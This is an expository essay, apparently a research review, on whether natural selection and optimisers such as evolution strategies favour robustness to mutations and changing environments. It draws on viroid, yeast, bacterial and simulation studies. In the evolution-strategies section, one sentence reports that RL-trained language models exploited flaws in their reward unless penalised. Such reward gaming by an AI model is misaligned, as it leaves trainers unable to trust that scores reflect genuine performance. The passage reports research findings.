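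Viroids, infectious strands of RNA that attack plants and contain no protein-coding genes, behaved similarly. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a competition between a fast-growing, fragile viroid and a slower, robust one with many neutral mutations. The fragile viroid did better in ordinary plants, but the robust one did better when the researchers irradiated the plants with ultraviolet light, which causes mutations. *Results from the Simulation Model of Competing Bit String Populations* reports that, between digital versions of two such viroids, the advantage switched from the fragile one to the robust one at a mutation rate of 0.059.

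In all these competitions, the researchers changed the mutation rate and looked at which population won. The results show that selection can favour breadth, but not how the winners would do in a colder habitat or with a different food supply.

### Recombination as a source of new genetic surroundings

Sexual reproduction also tests genes in different environments, because the rest of the genome is part of each gene's environment. Recombination mixes the parents' genes, so in each generation a particular version of a gene, called an allele, appears alongside different alleles of other genes.

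Suppose the rest of the genome comes in two equally common versions. Allele x gives a fitness of 1.5 with the first version and 0.5 with the second, while allele y gives 1.1 with both. Without recombination, x can stay with the first version, and that combination takes over. If recombination pairs x with both versions equally often, its average fitness is 1.0, so y spreads. If the first version comes to make up more than 60% of the population, x does better than y even with recombination.

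Livnat and colleagues proposed in 2008 that sex favours alleles that do well in many genetic combinations, a property they called mixability. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* examines whether success in existing combinations also predicts success in new ones. In models with many genes, the alleles that did better across existing combinations were also the most likely to do better across the much larger number of untested ones. This held whether organisms had one copy of each gene or two.

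This is the closest biological match so far to Wentworth's claim about many random samples. Each sample puts the allele among different genes, and selection favours alleles that also work in combinations they haven't yet been in. But the new combinations are made of genes already in the population, so an allele that works in many of them may still fail when the environment changes, for example in a frost.

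Recombination can also increase robustness to mutation. A child takes each of its genes from one parent or the other, so its genotype lies between theirs. *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008) finds that this concentrates populations in the parts of a neutral network where genotypes have many neutral neighbours. The population still needs enough genetic variety, and Szöllősi and Derényi say that even with recombination, the product of population size and mutation rate must be high.

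de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003), in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness*, add that selection for protective alleles may be stronger in sexual populations. Consider an allele that reduces the harm of mutations elsewhere in the genome. In a sexual population it keeps moving into genomes that already carry harmful mutations, where it helps at once. It can spread if this benefit, averaged over all those genomes, exceeds its cost. In a clonal population the allele stays with its original genome, and it gives an unmutated carrier no advantage.

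### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) randomly mutate the parameters of neural networks. One version makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's parameters and scores the copies. It then moves the original parameters in an average of the random directions, weighted towards those that scored well. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) points out that this optimises the average score over the distribution of noisy copies, not the score of the original network.

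If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average loss of the cloud is approximately

loss at the centre + (σ²/2) × Hessian trace

so ES has a built-in penalty on curvature. In the earlier model f(x) = a·b·x, with σ = 0.1, the average loss of the cloud is about 0.01 around (1, 1) and 0.50 around (10, 0.1). Gradient descent stays at either one, whereas ES tends to move from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1). This makes the parameters more tolerant of noise but, since both solutions compute the same function, no more robust to new inputs.

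*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* also tested the effect on a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk. The parameters that ES found withstood random changes much better than parameters of similar performance found by a genetic algorithm, which also uses mutation and selection, or by TRPO, a gradient-based method of reinforcement learning (training from rewards).

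The cloud's effect in larger networks is less clear. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that, as the number of parameters grows, ES becomes equivalent to estimating a gradient from small changes to the parameters. If σ is small enough, this estimate is close to the ordinary gradient, and the curvature penalty has little influence. According to the paper, ES is unlikely to work well at noise levels where the two gradients differ.

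*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports using ES to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, with a population of only 30 in each round. ES did better than reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle, and its results depended less on the starting model. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the researchers added a penalty, while models trained with ES behaved reasonably.

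*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that every noisy copy of a language model can be worse than the original even while training steadily improves the original. Curvature can produce this pattern. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 in one direction and a total curvature of 200 spread over very many directions. If the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, curvature raises the loss of each copy by about 1, while the slope typically raises or lowers it by about 0.1. All the copies are worse than the original, but those that moved down the slope are slightly less bad. Averaging the random changes, weighted by score, keeps the downhill movement and cancels much of the rest.

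Natural selection can't improve a genotype in this way, because the next generation has to come from the mutated offspring. ES discards its noisy copies and keeps the improved original, so it can succeed even if the copies work poorly. *ESSAM* (2026) combines ES with sharpness-aware minimisation, a separate method for seeking flat minima, to improve language models' mathematical reasoning.

### Does tolerance of mutations extend to the environment?

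Mutational robustness would help with environmental change if robustness to mutations and robustness to the environment depended on the same biological machinery. de Visser and colleagues describe three explanations for mutational robustness. Selection may favour it directly, or it may come automatically with a well-adapted trait. In the third explanation, called congruent evolution, selection favours tolerance of environmental disturbances, and tolerance of mutations follows as a side effect.

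J. B. S. Haldane used an explanation of this kind in 1930 for dominance, where one working copy of a gene is enough to hide the effect of a broken one. Unusual conditions may favour organisms that make more of an enzyme than they normally need. Because of this surplus, an organism with one broken copy still makes enough for ordinary conditions.

Congruence in this sense means that selection for robustness to environmental disturbances also produces robustness to mutations, whereas the LessWrong dispute is about the reverse. De Visser and colleagues treat environmental disturbances as the driving force because they are often more frequent than mutations and matter more for fitness. If the same mechanism protects against both, selection for breadth could also bring some environmental robustness. But a correlation between the two kinds of robustness in living organisms doesn't show that this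 has happened.

The protection also has to match the disturbance. Building a nest protects against the weather but not against random errors in development. de Visser and colleagues cite work on fruit flies in which the protein Hsp90 protected traits from environmental changes but did not reduce small random differences between the flies' left and right sides. They add that a stable trait is an advantage only if the best form of the trait stays the same when the environment changes. If winter favours white fur and summer favours brown, keeping one colour all year is a disadvantage.

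### Evidence from RNA and yeast

RNA gives a physical reason to expect congruence. Heat keeps a molecule moving between its most stable shape and others that need slightly more energy. In a theoretical study of RNA folding, Ancel and Fontana found in 2000 that the shapes a sequence takes on this way resemble those its mutants fold into. A sequence that keeps its shape despite heat therefore tends to keep it despite mutations.

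Szöllősi and Derényi looked for this relationship in 3,641 precursors of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. A precursor has to fold into a hairpin before the cell can process it. Borenstein and Ruppin had earlier found that natural precursors tolerate mutations better than random sequences with the same shape, and attributed this to direct selection. Szöllősi and Derényi showed that the earlier method produced too many fragile random sequences, which made the natural ones look more robust than they were.

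With a corrected sample, an average of 44% of the random sequences had more neutral mutations than the natural precursor, close to the 50% expected by chance. The precursors' mutants still stayed closer to the right shape than those of most random sequences, only 29% of which did better. Mutational robustness on this second measure correlated with robustness to heat at 0.73. Direct selection should be too weak to produce mutational robustness in most of these species, so Szöllősi and Derényi concluded that it was probably a side effect of selection for thermal stability.

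However, they measured robustness to heat at a constant 37 °C. This kind of robustness is how well a molecule copes with the thermal fluctuations that occur all the time, so we can't infer from the strong correlation how well its organism would cope with a warmer climate.

Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, used more varied conditions. He compared 4,656 yeast strains, each with a different gene deleted. He measured environmental robustness by counting the conditions in which a strain grew poorly, and mutational robustness by counting how often a second mutation killed or weakened it. The two counts had a rank correlation of 0.39, or 0.34 when he left out conditions involving small-molecule drugs, which can act much like gene deletions.

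A correlation of 0.39 leaves many exceptions, but noisy data probably account for some of them, because two laboratories' measures of environmental robustness also correlated with each other at only 0.39. Lehner concluded that genes that protect yeast from environmental change often also protect it from mutations, so selection for the first kind of protection may often produce the second.

Lehner's data also include a measure of how much the cells of one strain differ in shape while growing in the same medium. *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* used such differences to identify more than 300 gene products that protect against environmental variation, but Lehner counts the differences as random variation between cells. They had a correlation of only about 0.2 with growth across different conditions, so stability in one environment poorly predicted growth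 in others.

There is also some disagreement about what causes robustness. *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome* attributes robustness in yeast gene activity to direct selection. Deleting genes can't resolve the disagreement, because it shows what they do now but not why selection favoured them.

### Evolving the two kinds of robustness separately

Simulations allow researchers to select for one kind of robustness and see what happens to the other. Le Rouzic (2021), in *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*, modelled genes that switch each other up or down. A table W holds the strength of each gene's effect on the others, and a list P holds the genes' current activity. At each step the activity becomes

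new P = F(WP)

where F keeps every value between 0 and 1. Environmental disturbances change P, and mutations change W. Le Rouzic applied each kind of disturbance either at the start or after the network had settled, and also measured how stable its activity was without any disturbance.

Across 10,000 random networks, all five measures of robustness were positively correlated, and a single general factor accounted for 82% of their variation. The highest correlation, above 0.97, was between robustness to late environmental disturbances and robustness to late mutations. Le Rouzic explains that reducing the amount of a regulating protein has almost the same immediate effect on a gene as reducing the gene's sensitivity to it. The same was true of inputs and weights in a linear layer. Robustness to early environmental disturbances was less correlated with robustness to late mutations, at about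 0.62, because early disturbances pass through many more steps.

He then evolved populations of 1,000 six-gene networks for 10,000 generations. Selecting for one kind of robustness changed the others in the same direction, by 10% to 100% as much. But any two kinds could evolve in opposite directions when he selected for more of one and less of the other. He applied this selection artificially and doesn't claim that the same pressures exist in nature. When he selected only for the right gene activity, as might happen in nature, robustness rose noticeably only if mutations were large or frequent.

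Le Rouzic also cites a 2018 study by Odorico and colleagues, who selected networks for staying at an equilibrium but not for returning to it from elsewhere. The networks' mutational robustness increased while their environmental robustness fell, although the study did not select directly for either.

Evolution in a constant environment can make organisms respond less to environmental change. *Evolution of Robustness and Plasticity under Environmental Fluctuation* (2013) describes laboratory experiments and simulations in which, under fixed conditions, robustness to noise rose and plasticity (the extent to which traits change with the environment) fell. A lineage like this will keep its old traits in new conditions, which can help or harm it depending on whether those traits still suit the environment.

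In *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, Hermisson and Wagner ask which kinds of robustness might also protect organisms from major, unusual changes. They argue that such protection could help a species survive and spread, but must first have evolved through selection among individuals in more usual circumstances.

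## What survives when the environment keeps changing?

Winters, droughts and epidemics recur, and each one is another round of selection. A lineage that has been through many of them may cope well with the next. awenonian's committed-change argument doesn't rule this out, because the selection happened in past bad years.

### Why growth penalises variation

Suppose a plant population contains two types. The specialist leaves an average of 2.0 descendants in a wet year and 0.3 in a dry one, while the generalist leaves 1.0 in every year. Over one wet and one dry year, the specialist has the higher average, 1.15 against 1.0. But growth compounds, so the two years together multiply the number of specialists by 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. Their geometric mean fitness, the constant yearly factor that would give the same result, is √0.6, or about 0.77. After 20 alternating generations, the number of specialists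 has fallen to 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of its starting value, while the number of generalists is unchanged.

The logarithm of a lineage's size is a sum of yearly terms, log w, so long-run growth depends on the average of log w. If w has mean μ and variance σ², then

E[log w] ≈ log μ − σ²/2μ²

This formula comes from approximating the logarithm near μ by a parabola. The curve bends downwards, so a bad year lowers the logarithm more than an equally large good year raises it. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, gives an equivalent formula and notes that it works best when the variance is small relative to the mean. The specialist's variance is large, so the approximation gives a geometric mean of 0.88 instead of 0.77.

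Selection within a single generation does not favour a high geometric mean. The ratio of specialists to generalists doubles in a wet year and falls to 30% of its value in a dry one. The current ratio is the starting ratio multiplied by each year's factor, so the population needs no other record of past weather.

Gradient descent on an average loss doesn't penalize uneven performance, so it gave no advantage to the earlier solution B, which did equally well on common and rare cases, over the uneven solution A. In evolution, each generation multiplies the size of a lineage, so a single year without offspring ends it. In gradient descent, each batch adds a step to the parameters, and a network that does terribly on one batch stays in training.

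Some losses restore a similar penalty. Classifiers often train on the log loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The average log loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of p. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on half the examples and 0.1 on the other half has an average log loss of 1.20. A model that always gives it 0.5 has the same average probability but an average log loss of 0.69. But the penalty applies to variation in p, and two models with the same average log loss still rank equally, however unevenly their losses are spread.

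### Variation within and between generations

The specialists decline because they all have bad years at the same time. Suppose instead that the weather is local, and each year a random half of them grow in wet patches and the rest in dry ones. Each plant faces the same odds as before, but the number of specialists now grows by 15% every generation. After 20 generations there are about 16 times as many, if they have room to grow.

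Frank's general treatment uses ρ, the correlation between the reproductive success of two individuals of the same type. The variance of the type's average success is ρσ², so the penalty on its long-run growth is approximately ρσ²/2μ². The full penalty applies when individuals share the same weather (ρ = 1), and almost none applies to a large population spread over independent patches (ρ = 0). A ρ of 0.1 has the same effect as averaging over ten independent individuals.

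Wentworth's "many different random samples" could therefore mean two things in evolution. If organisms within a generation meet different conditions, selection averages over those conditions much as a minibatch averages over examples, and performing steadily across them brings no extra advantage. If a whole generation meets the same conditions and the next generation meets others, selection penalises variation in fitness between generations as well as low average fitness.

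Frank warns that the slogan "natural selection maximizes geometric mean fitness" misleads as often as it helps. One reason is that expected and typical outcomes can differ. If wet and dry years come in random order with equal probability, the expected number of specialists after 20 years is again about 16 times the starting number, provided nothing limits their growth. But a few very lucky histories account for most of that average. In 87% of histories, the specialists get fewer than the 13 wet years they need to avoid declining in number.

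When types compete for limited resources, the penalty for variation also depends on how common a type is. Frank shows that if the reproductive success of two types varies independently, the penalty is small for a rare type and grows as that type spreads. When the two are equally common, the type with the higher geometric mean has the advantage. One type eventually takes over, and it is more likely, though not certain, to be the one with the higher geometric mean.

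The calculation also assumes that a dry year has the same effect whatever came before it. *Strong environmental memory revealed by experimental evolution in static and fluctuating environments* describes a test of a related assumption, that a yeast lineage's fitness in a fluctuating environment is the average of its fitness in each condition. This assumption could fail because transitions between conditions might pose new challenges. The researchers tracked hundreds of thousands of genetically tagged lineages and, as the title indicates, found that earlier conditions had a strong lasting effect.

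### How long the good years last

The order of the years matters too. Suppose a habitat supports 1,000 plants, starting with 500 of each type, and ten wet years come in a row. The ratio of specialists to generalists doubles every year, reaching about 1,024 to 1, so we would expect only one generalist to be left. Another two or three wet years would probably remove it. If ten dry years follow, the specialists fall to 30% of their previous number each year and die out.

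The specialist's geometric mean over those 20 years is still 0.77, and the generalist's is still 1.0. This comparison assumes that both types are present throughout, but a real population can lose one of them before the 20 years are over. If good years eliminate the generalist before bad years return, only mutation or migration can bring it back.

Starting from equal numbers, the wait it can survive is roughly

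log N / log r

generations, where N is the population size and r is the specialist's relative advantage in good years. With r = 2, this is 10 generations for a population of 1,000 and 20 for a population of a million. With an advantage of only 10%, a population of 1,000 could keep its generalists for about 72 generations. Rare disasters are therefore a poor source of robustness. A frost every thousand generations may kill a whole population without ever having selected for hardiness in it.

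### Bet-hedging

A genotype's growth can vary less from year to year even if none of its organisms does well in all conditions. Suppose a second specialist has the first one's numbers reversed, leaving 0.3 descendants in wet years and 2.0 in dry ones. Each specialist has a geometric mean of 0.77. Another genotype produces both kinds of offspring at random, half of each, whatever kind the parent was. It multiplies by 1.15 every year, so it outgrows the generalist and both specialists.

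This strategy is called bet-hedging. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* gives a natural example in *E. coli*. In a fast-growing population, about one cell in a million stops growing. These "persisters" can survive an antibiotic treatment and restart the population. They are genetically identical to the other cells, and a population grown from a single persister contains the same small share of persisters.

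The mixed genotype is robust to the change even though many of the organisms that carry it are not. But in every generation it multiplies more slowly than the specialist suited to that year's conditions. In a wet year it multiplies by 1.15 while the wet-year specialist doubles, so a long run of wet years can eliminate a bet-hedger, just as it can eliminate a generalist.

Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, observed bet hedging evolve in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They founded 12 lines from one ancestor and moved them between still and shaken broth for 16 rounds. At the end of each round, they founded the next from a single colony that looked different from that round's founder, so a line could continue only if the appearance of its colonies kept changing.

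The lines at first did this through new mutations. Then, in two of them, a genotype appeared whose cells randomly switched production of an outer capsule on and off, so it formed both opaque and translucent colonies. Both switching genotypes lasted for the remaining seven rounds. The researchers always continued the control lines from colonies of the ancestral type, and none of these lines evolved switching.

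Beaumont and colleagues then repeated the selection on one of the switching genotypes but ignored the variants that switching produced. New mutants drove the genotype extinct every time, so it had persisted by switching rather than by growing faster than its competitors.

That genotype differed from the original ancestor by nine mutations, the last of which caused the switching. When the researchers put this mutation into the genotype's immediate ancestor, it raised fitness in still broth, where it had first appeared. In the original ancestor, it also caused switching but did not significantly raise fitness. The mutation could therefore become common because it was immediately useful, and the switching then helped at the next transfer. This fits the committed-change argument, since selection did not have to act on a future benefit.

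The experiment was unusually favourable to bet-hedging because founding each round from a single colony removed the competition between switchers and non-switchers. Beaumont and colleagues say that without this bottleneck, faster-growing non-switchers would have eliminated the switching genotype. Even with the bottleneck, ten of the 12 lines never evolved bet-hedging.

### Evolving agents in changing conditions

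In simulations, researchers can vary conditions within a generation and between generations separately. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) did this in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, using small neural networks that steer a cart to keep two poles balanced on it. They varied the slope and friction of the ground and the starting positions and speeds of the cart and poles. Each network's score was the average number of time steps, out of 1,000, before a pole tipped too far or the cart left its track.

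Every network in a generation went through the same set of trials. In one version the set stayed fixed for the whole experiment, in another it changed every generation, and in a third it changed every 100 generations. The researchers then tested the evolved networks on 1,000 new conditions from the same ranges.

| Set of trials | Best number of trials per network | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
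| Fixed | 200 | 658.7 |
| New every generation | 25 | 709.5 |
| New every 100 generations | 25 | 760.2 |

With a fixed set of conditions, adding trials helped up to a point but never made up for the lack of change between generations. However, changing the set every generation produced worse networks than changing it every 100 generations, even though it exposed the population to far more conditions. With 100 networks, 25 trials each and a total of 50 million trials, changing the set every 100 generations exposes a population to roughly 5,000 conditions.

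In a separate comparison, Milano and colleagues found that changing the environment at any interval from 10 to 200 generations worked about equally well, while longer intervals and constant change did worse. They suggest that new conditions must last long enough for useful mutations to accumulate. Both the genes and the behaviour of the networks changed most when the interval was 100 generations, and the amount of change correlated with performance at about 0.5. These results are consistent with their explanation but don't establish it. To check whether a few environments had helped evolution much more than the rest, they let copies of the same populations evolve in 100 different environments. Early on, all the environments helped by similar amounts.

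The test conditions were new, but they came from the same ranges as the old ones, so many independent environments provided evidence about the next. We can't infer from the scores how the networks would do on a slope steeper than any in those ranges. The networks could also sense the slope and friction, so a robust network could change its behaviour to suit the ground.

Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, distinguish this kind of robustness from the ability to evolve quickly after a change. They list several scores that could reward robustness, including the average fitness across conditions, the worst case and low variation, but used only the average in their experiments. They warn that the highest-scoring network in a run has usually been tested in easy conditions, so they retested candidates in new conditions before choosing a winner.

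Pagliuca and Nolfi compared algorithms on pole balancing, car racing and a task for a swarm of robots. Three algorithms that optimise a distribution of parameters (CMA-ES, xNES and sNES) did better than two that search for a single network (a standard evolutionary strategy and NEAT). They offer two possible reasons. Solutions that tolerate changes in their parameters may also tolerate changes in the environment, as Lehner's yeast data suggest. The three more successful algorithms also build up their estimate of the gradient over many generations, so the estimate averages over past conditions and may lead the search towards robust solutions.

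### How much noise helps

A lineage can also survive repeated changes by adapting again each time, and robustness may slow that adaptation. Kaneko explored this trade-off in *Evolution of Robustness and Plasticity under Environmental Fluctuation* with simulated networks of 64 genes that switch one another on and off. Fitness depended on whether eight target genes ended up on, and random noise disturbed the genes' activity as each organism developed.

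In one model of evolving gene networks, the environment changed every generation, when the genes that receive outside signals were given new random values. Average fitness was highest at an intermediate noise level of about 0.05, close to the minimum at which robustness evolves. With much more noise, the networks evolved to be so stable that they could not keep up with the changes. Robustness never evolved when noise was much lower, and some individuals always had low fitness.

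In a second version, the environment determined which genes should be on. Every 10 generations, the target switched between all eight genes and only four. An intermediate noise level was again best, but this time it was about 0.008, so the best level depends on the model and the kind of change.

At the best noise level, the networks' sensitivity to noise and mutation rose and fell over the generations. When the environment switched only once, sensitivity rose while the population was adapting and fell again as the population settled. The high average fitness here comes from a lineage that keeps changing its genes, so it isn't evidence that any one network does well in all the environments.

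### Results from 105 pairs of environments

Most studies of this kind use only one pair of environments, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from environmental change or from the particular pair chosen. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) used 105 pairs in *The variability of evolvability*. Each simulated organism was a ring of 22 cells in which a network of genes controlled how a pattern developed over time. Fitness measured how closely the pattern matched a target, on a scale from 0 to 1.

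The two targets in a pair came from applying the same simple rule to different starting patterns, and each organism began developing from the current target's starting pattern. One genotype could therefore succeed at both targets if it used that starting pattern. Populations of 1,000 evolved for 10,000 generations, either with one target throughout or with the target switching every 300 generations.

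Petak and colleagues compared the highest values that maximum and average fitness reached during the runs. Switching between targets had no consistent effect on maximum fitness. It helped in some pairs of targets and hurt in others, where adapting to one target left the population poorly placed to adapt to the other. Switching raised average fitness overall. In 15 pairs studied more closely, networks from changing environments also tolerated mutations better than networks from constant ones, although the simulation never selected for this directly.

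They suggest that the populations had found wider peaks. A population on a narrow peak has probably moved off it by the time the old environment returns, whereas one on a wide peak may still be on or near it. If so, recurring change, as well as mutation, leads populations to wider peaks.

Results for robustness to the switch itself were mixed. In two of the 15 pairs, populations consistently evolved genotypes that did well in both environments by developing differently in each. In other pairs, individuals were good at only one target at a time, and the population evolved toward the new target after every switch. In two of those pairs, populations adapted faster over successive switches because a growing share of mutations produced offspring better suited to the new target.

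In most of the 105 experiments, fitness dropped more at later switches than at earlier ones, because populations had reached higher fitness before the switch. The fitness they dropped to also rose over time. If robustness means how little performance falls, it decreased in most of these populations. Populations that became more tolerant of mutations did not necessarily become more tolerant of environmental change, even though that change seems to have produced their tolerance of mutations.

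*A Publish-Subscribe Model of Genetic Networks* reports the opposite combination, an increase in robustness with little change in breadth. Its simulated networks evolved in either a stable or a noisy environment. Those from the noisy environment coped more consistently with noise, but one, two or three mutations reduced fitness by similar amounts in both groups.

Simulations also give conflicting results on how fluctuation affects breadth. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, compared digital organisms from constant and cyclic environments and reported selection for variation in traits. Petak and colleagues instead found that mutants became more alike. They kept only the top 100 organisms in each generation, and they note that a different selection method might change their results.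 Milano and colleagues also kept only the best scorers. Neither of these last two studies let organisms reproduce in proportion to their performance, so neither directly tests the geometric mean calculation.

### When no generalist is available

Sometimes different environments favour incompatible traits. Trubenová, Krejca and colleagues (2019), in *Surfing on the seascape*, modelled populations that face a series of threats, such as different parasites. In one scenario, each threat favours a different version of the gene at every position in the genome, so a population that becomes better adapted to one threat becomes worse adapted to all the others.

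With two such threats, a genome fully adapted to one is not adapted to the other at all, and a genome split evenly between them is half adapted to each. If fitness is the share of positions that suit the current threat, every possible genome has an arithmetic mean fitness of ½ across the two. The geometric mean is ½ for the even split and 0 for a genome fully adapted to one threat. But selection doesn't lead directly to the even split, because while either threat lasts, it favours every mutation that makes the genome better suited to that threat.

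Trubenová and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how often the threats change. If each threat lasts a long time, the population adapts to it almost fully and then loses most of its fitness at the next change. When threats change frequently, each new one interrupts adaptation to the last, so the population never becomes very fit but avoids the large losses.

Frequent switching may instead favour genotypes with low penetrance, which produce their usual trait less reliably, because mutations can easily give them traits suited to other environments. *Global geometry of the genotype-phenotype map illuminates a trade-off* (2026) studied this with a model in which the target switched every 10 or every 100 generations. A lineage of such genotypes can persist through many switches even though no single genotype in it is robust to them.

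## Can past changes prepare a lineage for new ones?

awenonian's first comment objected that gradient descent and evolution have no memory, so they can't register how robust an optimum is. Neither process keeps a log of past conditions. But every step starts from the genomes or parameters that earlier steps left behind, so two populations in identical habitats today can differ because their ancestors' habitats differed. A bacterium whose ancestors survived an antibiotic may carry a resistance gene that its relatives lack. The gene is an effect of past selection, and it will be there whether or not the antibiotic comes back.

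Such effects can help in two ways. A genotype may keep working after the environment changes without any new mutation, which is what Wentworth meant by robust. Or it may do badly at first but need only a mutation or two to recover, so the lineage adapts quickly, which is a matter of evolvability.

### Goals built from the same parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits while switching the task every 20 generations. In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Parter, Kashtan and Alon used the same method to test how such circuits would perform on new tasks.

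Each circuit consists of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both of their inputs are 1. A string of bits specifies the wiring. The circuit has four inputs, x, y, w and z, and its fitness is the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gives the right answer. One goal is

(x differs from y) OR (w differs from z)

and 20 generations later it might become

(x equals y) OR (w differs from z)

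The right answer now differs for 8 of the 16 combinations, so a circuit that was perfect for the first goal scores 50% on the second. Over 100,000 generations, the goal switches about 5,000 times. Kashtan and Alon called these goals "modularly varying" because each combines the same few subproblems in a different way.

After a few thousand generations, populations often recovered from a switch within one generation, usually through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved with a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to reach the new goal and needed about five times as many mutations.

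To find the cause, Parter and colleagues checked which positions in the genome changed along with the goal. In one circuit, a mutation at either of two positions rewired a whole part of the circuit, for example from "differs" to "equals". They found similar positions in simulated RNA molecules, where the goal was a folded shape and one section alternated between an open loop and a closed hairpin. The sequence of that section varied a lot between molecules in populations that had only ever needed the open loop, but it varied little in populations with a changing goal, because nearly every molecule there kept a loop that a single mutation could close.

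These genomes retain usable information about past goals, which answers the memory objection for changes that recur. But the circuits were not robust to the switch itself, since each one still failed until a mutation occurred. Although they were readier for a change of goal, they were less tolerant of mutations than circuits evolved under a fixed goal. In Petak and colleagues' simulated rings of cells, however, switching between targets made networks more tolerant of mutations.

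Kashtan and Alon's best-known result was that changing goals made the circuits modular, with a separate part for each subproblem. This result may be less secure, because a team that Wentworth mentored later tried to replicate it and tentatively concluded that it did not hold up. The original's outdated conventions made the attempt difficult. In the gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, modularity did not increase whether all of the target alternated or only half of it. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* looked for the pattern in nature by comparing the metabolism of bacteria with the variability of their habitats. The title of a later paper, *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, shows that the link is in dispute.

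### Goals that the population had never met

All the circuit goals have the form

f(g(x, y), h(w, z))

so one part of the circuit can deal with x and y, another with w and z, and a third can combine their answers. Of the 65,536 possible functions of four yes-or-no inputs, only 520 have this form. Parter and colleagues tested new goals both inside and outside this family. They mixed equal numbers from a fixed-goal population and a changing-goal population, set a new goal, and recorded whose descendants took over.

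| New goal | Contests won by the changing-goal population |
|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination (RNA) | about 68% |
| Familiar parts in a new combination (circuits) | about 75% |
| One unfamiliar part (circuits) | about 70% |
| Randomly chosen function (circuits) | about 50% |

When one part was unfamiliar, the RNA populations did not differ significantly in how fast they adapted. For circuits, a history of change helped with new goals that shared the structure of the old ones but made no difference with random goals. When the training goals shared no structure, populations usually failed to adapt well to any of them. Some pairs of goals without shared structure had solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations evolved to switch quickly between the two goals in such a pair, but they generally did very poorly on new goals.

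But the adaptable circuits usually contained more gates than their current goal required. When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and applied even slight selection for smaller circuits, the circuits' ability to produce useful variants declined within a few tens of generations. A long period without change can therefore remove the effects of past changes, much as ten good years in a row could eliminate the generalist plants.

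### Too good a fit to the past

A population can also adapt so closely to its past environments that it does worse in new ones. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, compare this to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

Kouvaris and colleagues simulated a network of genes that controls how an organism develops. One can picture the organism as an insect with four features, such as front wings and antennae, each of which has two possible forms. There are eight possible insects if each pattern and its exact opposite count as one. They selected for only three of these, switching from one to the next. Afterwards they gave the evolved network random starting activity and recorded which insects it produced.

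The result depended on how long each target lasted. With a switch every two generations, the network always produced a single compromise insect, which had the most common form of each feature and matched none of the three targets. When each target lasted 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target. At 40,000 generations, it produced all three and, much less often, three new combinations of their features. No rate of switching led to all eight.

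As evolution went on, the match to the three past targets kept improving, but the match to the full set of eight eventually got worse. Random noise in the targets delayed this decline, and a penalty on strong connections between genes prevented it. A penalty that pushed all connections equally towards zero, leaving few of them, worked best, and networks evolved under it produced all eight insects.

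The penalty works by removing connections that reflect coincidences in past targets. Suppose wings and a tail went together in two of the three past targets. A connection between the genes for wings and those for the tail would then improve fitness a little on average. If the penalty on the connection is larger than this benefit, selection removes the connection, and insects with wings but no tail become easy to produce.

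This depends on the penalty suiting the family of targets. Here the features varied independently, so a network with few connections was the right one. If all future insects had needed wings and a tail together, the penalty would have removed a useful connection. Kouvaris and colleagues also found that too strong a penalty stopped the network from learning anything. They made the connections mutate much more slowly than the starting activity, reasoning that development can only guide variation if it changes more slowly than the traits it controls.

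Their model holds just one genotype at a time and keeps a mutation only if it improves fitness in the current environment. Evolvability still increased, so it can arise without competition between lineages. The model resembles SGD, which also improves a single solution step by step and can also penalize connections. The committed-change argument still applies, because the network would have been the same whichever of the other five insects came next.

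### Selection between lineages

When several lineages coexist, selection can act on how well each one adapts, a process called lineage selection. Suppose every lineage must produce a particular mutant by a deadline or die out, and descendants of the survivors replace the lineages that die. A lineage that produces the mutant more reliably will then spread, even if its cells grow no faster than those of other lineages.

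Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, set up such a competition with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the bacterium in which Beaumont and colleagues saw bet-hedging evolve. They used two forms, one that makes a lot of cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of still broth, and one that makes no cellulose. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. A mat gives mutants without cellulose a place to grow, and cells without cellulose use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours mutants that can colonise the surface.

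The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. Each lineage began with a single mat-forming genotype and had six days to produce a mutant without cellulose. The researchers founded the next culture from one colony of that mutant, which then had three days to produce a mat-former, and so on. If no colony of the required form appeared, the lineage went extinct, and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

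In two groups, lineages that had lost a DNA repair gene took over. The loss raised their genome-wide mutation rate 300-fold in one group and 350-fold in the other. A third group died out at the 48th switch. The fourth went through 80 switches with no rise in its overall mutation rate, but one lineage became very good at switching, and that lineage's descendants replaced all the others.

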